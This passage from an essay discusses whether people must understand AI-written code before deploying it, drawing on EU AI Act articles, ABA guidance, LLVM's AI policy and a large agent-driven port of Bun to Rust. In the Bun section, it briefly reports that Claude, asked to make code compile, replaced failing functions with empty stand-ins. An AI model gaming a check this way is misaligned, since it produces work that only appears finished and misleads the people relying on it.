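A check before merging would give the team someone who knows about the 9 requests, so the need to trace what went wrong is a strong reason to have at least one person understand each important behaviour. That understanding matters less for compensation. A customer who has paid three times can get the money back from the shop whether or not anyone there understood the code, and the court in *Mata v. Avianca* fined lawyers who hadn't known that the cases they cited were invented.

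In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its owners. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised for, and many accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes.

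A reviewer who has to approve twice as many pull requests as before is in a similar position, with their name on the approval if one fails. Almost half of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues feared ending up in this position.

Requiring reviewers to understand what they approve wouldn't give them control, which is Elish's main concern. Suppose a reviewer learns from a quiz that one click can send 9 requests but has no time to fix the code and no authority to refuse it. Passing the quiz then leaves the reviewer worse off, because the company has a record that they knew about the problem. To protect reviewers, a rule would have to give them the right to block a change and enough time to use it. Even then, they might hesitate to block changes. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who must file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it.

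### Understanding in order to take part

Litt thinks people need "a rich set of concepts" about a system to come up with good ideas for changing it, and that colleagues who share those concepts can discuss it more easily. This argument doesn't depend on faults or blame. In the payment example, a programmer who knows that the client already makes 3 attempts may realise that the shop needs longer gaps between them, while one who doesn't know will probably keep asking for more attempts.

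The evidence that people need to understand what they deploy is indirect. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, students who had used an agent started from better games but did no better at adding features to them, apparently because they understood the code less well. However, they had to add those features without an agent. Nobody seems to have tested whether people who understand the code give agents better instructions. Product managers have long directed software projects without reading code, so knowing how a product behaves is probably enough to direct work on many ideas.

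Litt's argument is also a better reason to want understanding for oneself than to demand it from others. It doesn't apply, for example, to someone who asks an agent for a script to rename a folder of photos and then deletes the script, because that person has no project to take part in.

People can also gain this understanding without reading code line by line. Claude wrote a script to move Litt's website to a new framework, but Litt found the script hard to review because he didn't know the framework. He had Claude build a kind of video game in which he carried out the move one step at a time, with the old and new sites side by side. He says this gave him an understanding similar to what he would have gained by doing the work by hand, in much less time.

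In *Read Less, Steer More*, the programmer ezyang recommends getting involved even earlier. He thinks people who treat an agent's output as code to read "have already lost the game". He wants them to treat the agent as a very fast typist and correct it until the code is what they would have written. They would then have much less to catch up on later, but this is hard to do with an agent that works for hours on its own.

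### What the rules ask for

Laws and professional rules deal with two kinds of understanding. One is knowing what an AI system can and can't do, and the other is knowing what a particular piece of its output says or does. A programmer can have either kind without the other. For example, they may know that coding agents sometimes overlook files outside the ones they edit, but not that this wrapper can send 9 requests.

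The European Union's AI Act is mostly about knowing what AI systems can do. Article 4 originally required organisations that supply AI systems, and "deployers" who use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had enough AI literacy. The Act's definition of AI literacy, which appears in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, covers the knowledge and skills needed to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks.

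The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since late July, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones in particular.

Articles 14 and 26 are stricter but cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

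The 2026 regulation left the wording of both articles unchanged but delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, will apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was August 2026. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in August 2028. By then the European Commission may have limited Article 14 for some of those products, if other safety laws protect people at least as well.

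So as of December 2026, neither article requires anything of operators yet. Ordinary use of a coding agent on an online shop wouldn't fall under them later, because it isn't one of the high-risk uses. Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 requires the supplier to make understanding possible but doesn't require overseers to prove that they understand. Its closest thing to a check on a single output is its rule for systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

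American lawyers have guidance on both kinds of understanding. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024) advises that lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what their AI tools can and can't do, though they don't have to become experts. They should also check the output independently, and how much depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on some of a client's contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read all the others. But before submitting anything to a court, lawyers have to review the analysis and the cited cases. The opinion is advisory, and the states set the binding rules.

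Open-source projects, which accept code from strangers, have rules that are closer to a comprehension check. LLVM is a widely used collection of software for building compilers, which turn source code into instructions a processor can run. A draft of its AI policy, in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2025), made contributors responsible for reviewing, testing and understanding everything they submitted.

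LLVM changed the wording in the policy it adopted. Contributors must read and review all AI-generated code and text before asking anyone else to review it, and they should be able to answer questions about their work. This is easier to enforce because reviewers can see whether someone answers, but can't observe understanding directly. The policy also discourages contributors from simply passing reviewers' comments to an AI. Its main purpose is to protect reviewers' time. Under its "golden rule", the project should gain more from accepting someone's work than its reviewers spend on checking it.

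| Rule | What people need to understand | Would passing a quiz on the AI's work be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4 | The AI systems they use, and the risks | No. The organisation has to support learning about AI systems, and no individual has to reach a set level |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system's capacities and limitations, and how to interpret its output | No. The supplier has to design the system so that people can oversee it |
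| AI Act, Article 26 | Enough to oversee a high-risk system competently | No. A quiz on the system could be evidence of competence, but the overseer also needs training, authority and support |
| Formal Opinion 512 | What the tool can and can't do, and whether its output is sound | No. The lawyer still has to verify the output, for instance by looking up the cases |
| LLVM's AI policy | Their own contribution, well enough to answer questions | Partly. It would be good preparation, but contributors must also read everything and label substantial AI-generated content |

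None of these rules requires a quiz, and passing one wouldn't be enough to comply with any of them. A quiz would help most with LLVM's policy, because reviewers there will ask about the particular change. For the AI Act, a better quiz would cover the AI system itself, such as which kinds of applicant a hiring tool tends to misjudge. Some projects ban AI-generated contributions however well the contributor understands the code, so a quiz would make no difference. One is QEMU, another open-source project, whose ban LLVM's policy lists among its influences.

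### Trusting work that nobody has read

Programmers have always relied on work they don't understand. Hardly anyone reads the instructions a compiler produces, and on a large team every change depends on thousands of files other people wrote. If programmers had to understand all of it, they would never release anything. On this view, people insist on understanding an agent's code only because they aren't yet used to agents, and they will stop once agents are reliable enough.

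But this trust usually depends on someone else's understanding. Most programmers can ignore how LLVM works because its maintainers understand it, and because so many people use it that someone would probably have run into a serious fault already. A compiler also works from a precisely defined language, while the wrapper came from a one-sentence request. Only one shop uses the wrapper, and if the shop's programmer doesn't understand it, probably nobody does.

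The differences could shrink as agents improve. An agent that always read the client's file before wrapping it would deserve more trust. One that could search a project's whole history might explain a change better than a colleague who made it two years ago and has forgotten why.

A computer-checked proof can replace more human understanding than a compiler's good record can. LLVM's policy gives an example of a good contribution by linking to a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a change to the compiler preserves what programs do. A reviewer doesn't have to follow such a proof but does have to know what it proves. For example, a correct proof that the wrapper calls the client at most 3 times wouldn't stop the shop from sending 9 requests.

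Tests and careful releases may also protect people better than understanding does. A team can release a change to 1% of customers first and watch for errors, or keep the old version ready to switch back to within minutes. It can also run the new version in "shadow mode", which means processing copies of real requests without using the results. These methods don't depend on anyone's memory and can reveal faults that nobody thought to ask about.

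Staged releases and rollbacks work best for faults that show up quickly and are easy to reverse. A release to 1% of customers would reveal the payment wrapper's fault only if the payment service happened to fail that week. Switching back to the old version would prevent further extra charges but wouldn't refund customers already charged three times. A test with a fake payment service that never responds would catch the fault, but somebody has to think of that case first.

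Thinking of such cases is also the main work in writing a good quiz, so a team can often write the quiz and the test together. The few lines of code that show that the right answer is 9 can stay in the project as a test that fails if the number is above 3. The test will protect customers long after the programmer has forgotten the quiz or left the company. If a team has time for only one, it should usually choose the test.

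The legal scholar Ben Green raised a different objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after studying 41 policies. He found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed systems look acceptable and letting governments and vendors shift blame to the staff who use the systems. For example, an agency can defend an unreliable tool by pointing out that a human makes the final decision.

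A comprehension check could serve the same purpose. A company could release a poorly tested product and, when it failed, point to perfect quiz scores. Green proposes that before institutions adopt a system, they justify using it and show evidence that the planned oversight works. By that standard, no company could yet justify relying on quizzes as its main protection, because no trial has shown that quizzes help professionals catch faults.

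Sterz and colleagues agree that the research on human oversight is mixed, but they cite cases where people did catch a system's errors and warn against dismissing oversight before working out when it is effective. Both positions seem compatible with using quizzes, as long as companies still have to test their products even when people get perfect scores.

### A million new lines

Some changes are too large for one person to read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He was tired of fixing crashes and memory leaks that Rust is designed to prevent. In May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once, he translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days.

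The change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to read them. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have taken about a year to do the port by hand, and couldn't have fixed or improved Bun in the meantime. He works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in 2025, so he isn't neutral, but he gives an unusually detailed account of how he checked the work.

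Bun already had about 60,000 tests, which make well over a million individual checks. They are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. For every copy of Claude that wrote code, at least two others saw only the diff and had to find reasons it was wrong. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and confirmed that the tests were really running. He also watched how the agents worked. When Claude was told to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, so Sumner changed the instructions.

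By July, the team knew of 19 things the port had broken and had fixed them all. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had been running on it since June, and according to Sumner "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which convinced him that the port was in use.

The port is good evidence that a team can safely release code that no one has read in full, but Sumner and his colleagues understood a lot about it. They knew what Bun was supposed to do, and they could compare the new version with the old one. Sumner had also asked for a close translation, and he says anyone who understands the Zig code will understand the Rust code. A team that asks an agent for a new program has no earlier version to compare it with, and usually no large set of tests.

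Most of the faults in the port came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one case, an assertion checked a value and also added a file to a list. The Zig assertion ran in every version of the program, but the Rust one did not run in the version that users received, so the list broke for some users even though it worked for the developers.

Another fault arose because Claude had used 64 as a temporary value where the original had 2,048, with a comment describing it as a stand-in. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects.

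Someone could have asked about either behaviour without reading a million lines. Asking "Which of Bun's limits did the port change?" might have led to the comment about the stand-in. An automatic search for temporary values could also have found it, probably with less effort, and a similar search could look for assertions with side effects. For a translation this large, people probably gain more from deciding what to search for than from answering questions about individual files.

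### Should engineers still read the code?

*The Z/L Continuum* (Volkov, 2026) names the engineers' version of this debate after Mario Zechner and Ryan Lopopolo, who spoke at the same conference. Lopopolo, who works at OpenAI, argued that code is now free to produce and that people no longer need to concern themselves with implementation. As Volkov explains Lopopolo's method, people who catch a mistake should add an automatic check or an instruction that prevents it from recurring, because people are unreliable at catching the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

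Zechner, who created the coding agent Pi, replied that agents pile up errors without learning from them, and that when a product later breaks, people who haven't read its code can't rely on themselves to fix it. He doesn't mind people skipping unimportant code, but he wants them to read every line of critical code.

Volkov first placed engineers on a line between the two, then decided to place tasks on it instead. The same engineer might ignore the code for an internal chart and read every line of a login system. He thinks engineers should ask "what proof does this specific change need?" instead of whether to read code.

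Volkov also cites a survey of 22,000 engineers in which incidents per pull request rose by 242%. But at the company that doubled its output, the share of reverts fell slightly. Both findings may be right, because He and colleagues counted reverts rather than incidents. Neither shows whether more reading would have prevented the failures.

### More understanding where mistakes do more harm

Zechner and Volkov both want the most scrutiny for the most dangerous changes. Volkov would have people read every line that deals with logins, payments, permissions or data that nobody can restore. For other changes, he would rely more on tests, monitoring and the ability to undo a release, and would have one agent check what another wrote.

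Reviewers' tools don't help them much with this. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) note that AI presents risky and harmless code with the same confidence, so people spread their effort without regard to risk. They worked with 17 practitioners to design a tool that marks how risky each file and line is. They then showed an animation of it to 43 practitioners, 63% of whom expected it to reduce their reviewing effort. Nobody had yet used the tool on real work, so the result shows only that the idea appeals to people.

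Marking risky lines wouldn't be enough for the payment change, however. Even if the tool correctly highlighted the whole wrapper, someone could read every highlighted line and still wrongly believe that one click sends 3 requests, because the client's file isn't part of the change. People should therefore have to understand what the system does, whichever files produce that behavior. They can learn this by reading lines, but running the case is often a better way.

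A team could set its requirements roughly like this:

| If the work is wrong | Example | What at least one person should be able to predict |
|---|---|---|
| People will notice quickly and can easily undo it | A button's colour | Nothing in particular, if someone looks at the result |
| People may not notice, but can correct it later | A sales forecast used for a first draft of a budget | How the result changes when the main assumptions change |
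| People may not notice in time, and can't fully undo the harm | The payment wrapper | What happens when each outside service fails, and how to stop it |

LLVM's policy already has one limited exception, which lets a bot that uses AI maintain the files for one of the project's build systems. The project considers any further exceptions case by case.

This approach is difficult because someone has to judge the possible harm before knowing exactly what the change does. Zechner thinks people find out which code is critical by reading it, while Volkov suggests asking an agent. An agent can quickly list what a change might affect, but it may leave out the same file it overlooked when writing the code. A busy programmer also has a reason to call a change harmless.

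A simple rule could help with both problems. For example, any change to code that a payment passes through would need a check, even if the change is a single number in a settings file. The team would have to keep an up-to-date list of such code, but wouldn't have to judge every pull request from scratch. The rule would also apply to some trivial changes, and those checks could be a single question.

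A team might also merge two hundred harmless changes in a year, with a good reason to skip the check each time, and then find that nobody can explain how the product works. Setting requirements for each change separately can't prevent this. Once every few months, the team could choose an important part of the product and have someone predict how it would behave in a few difficult cases, even if no recent change to it had needed a check. If nobody can, the team should learn how that part works before asking an agent to build on it.
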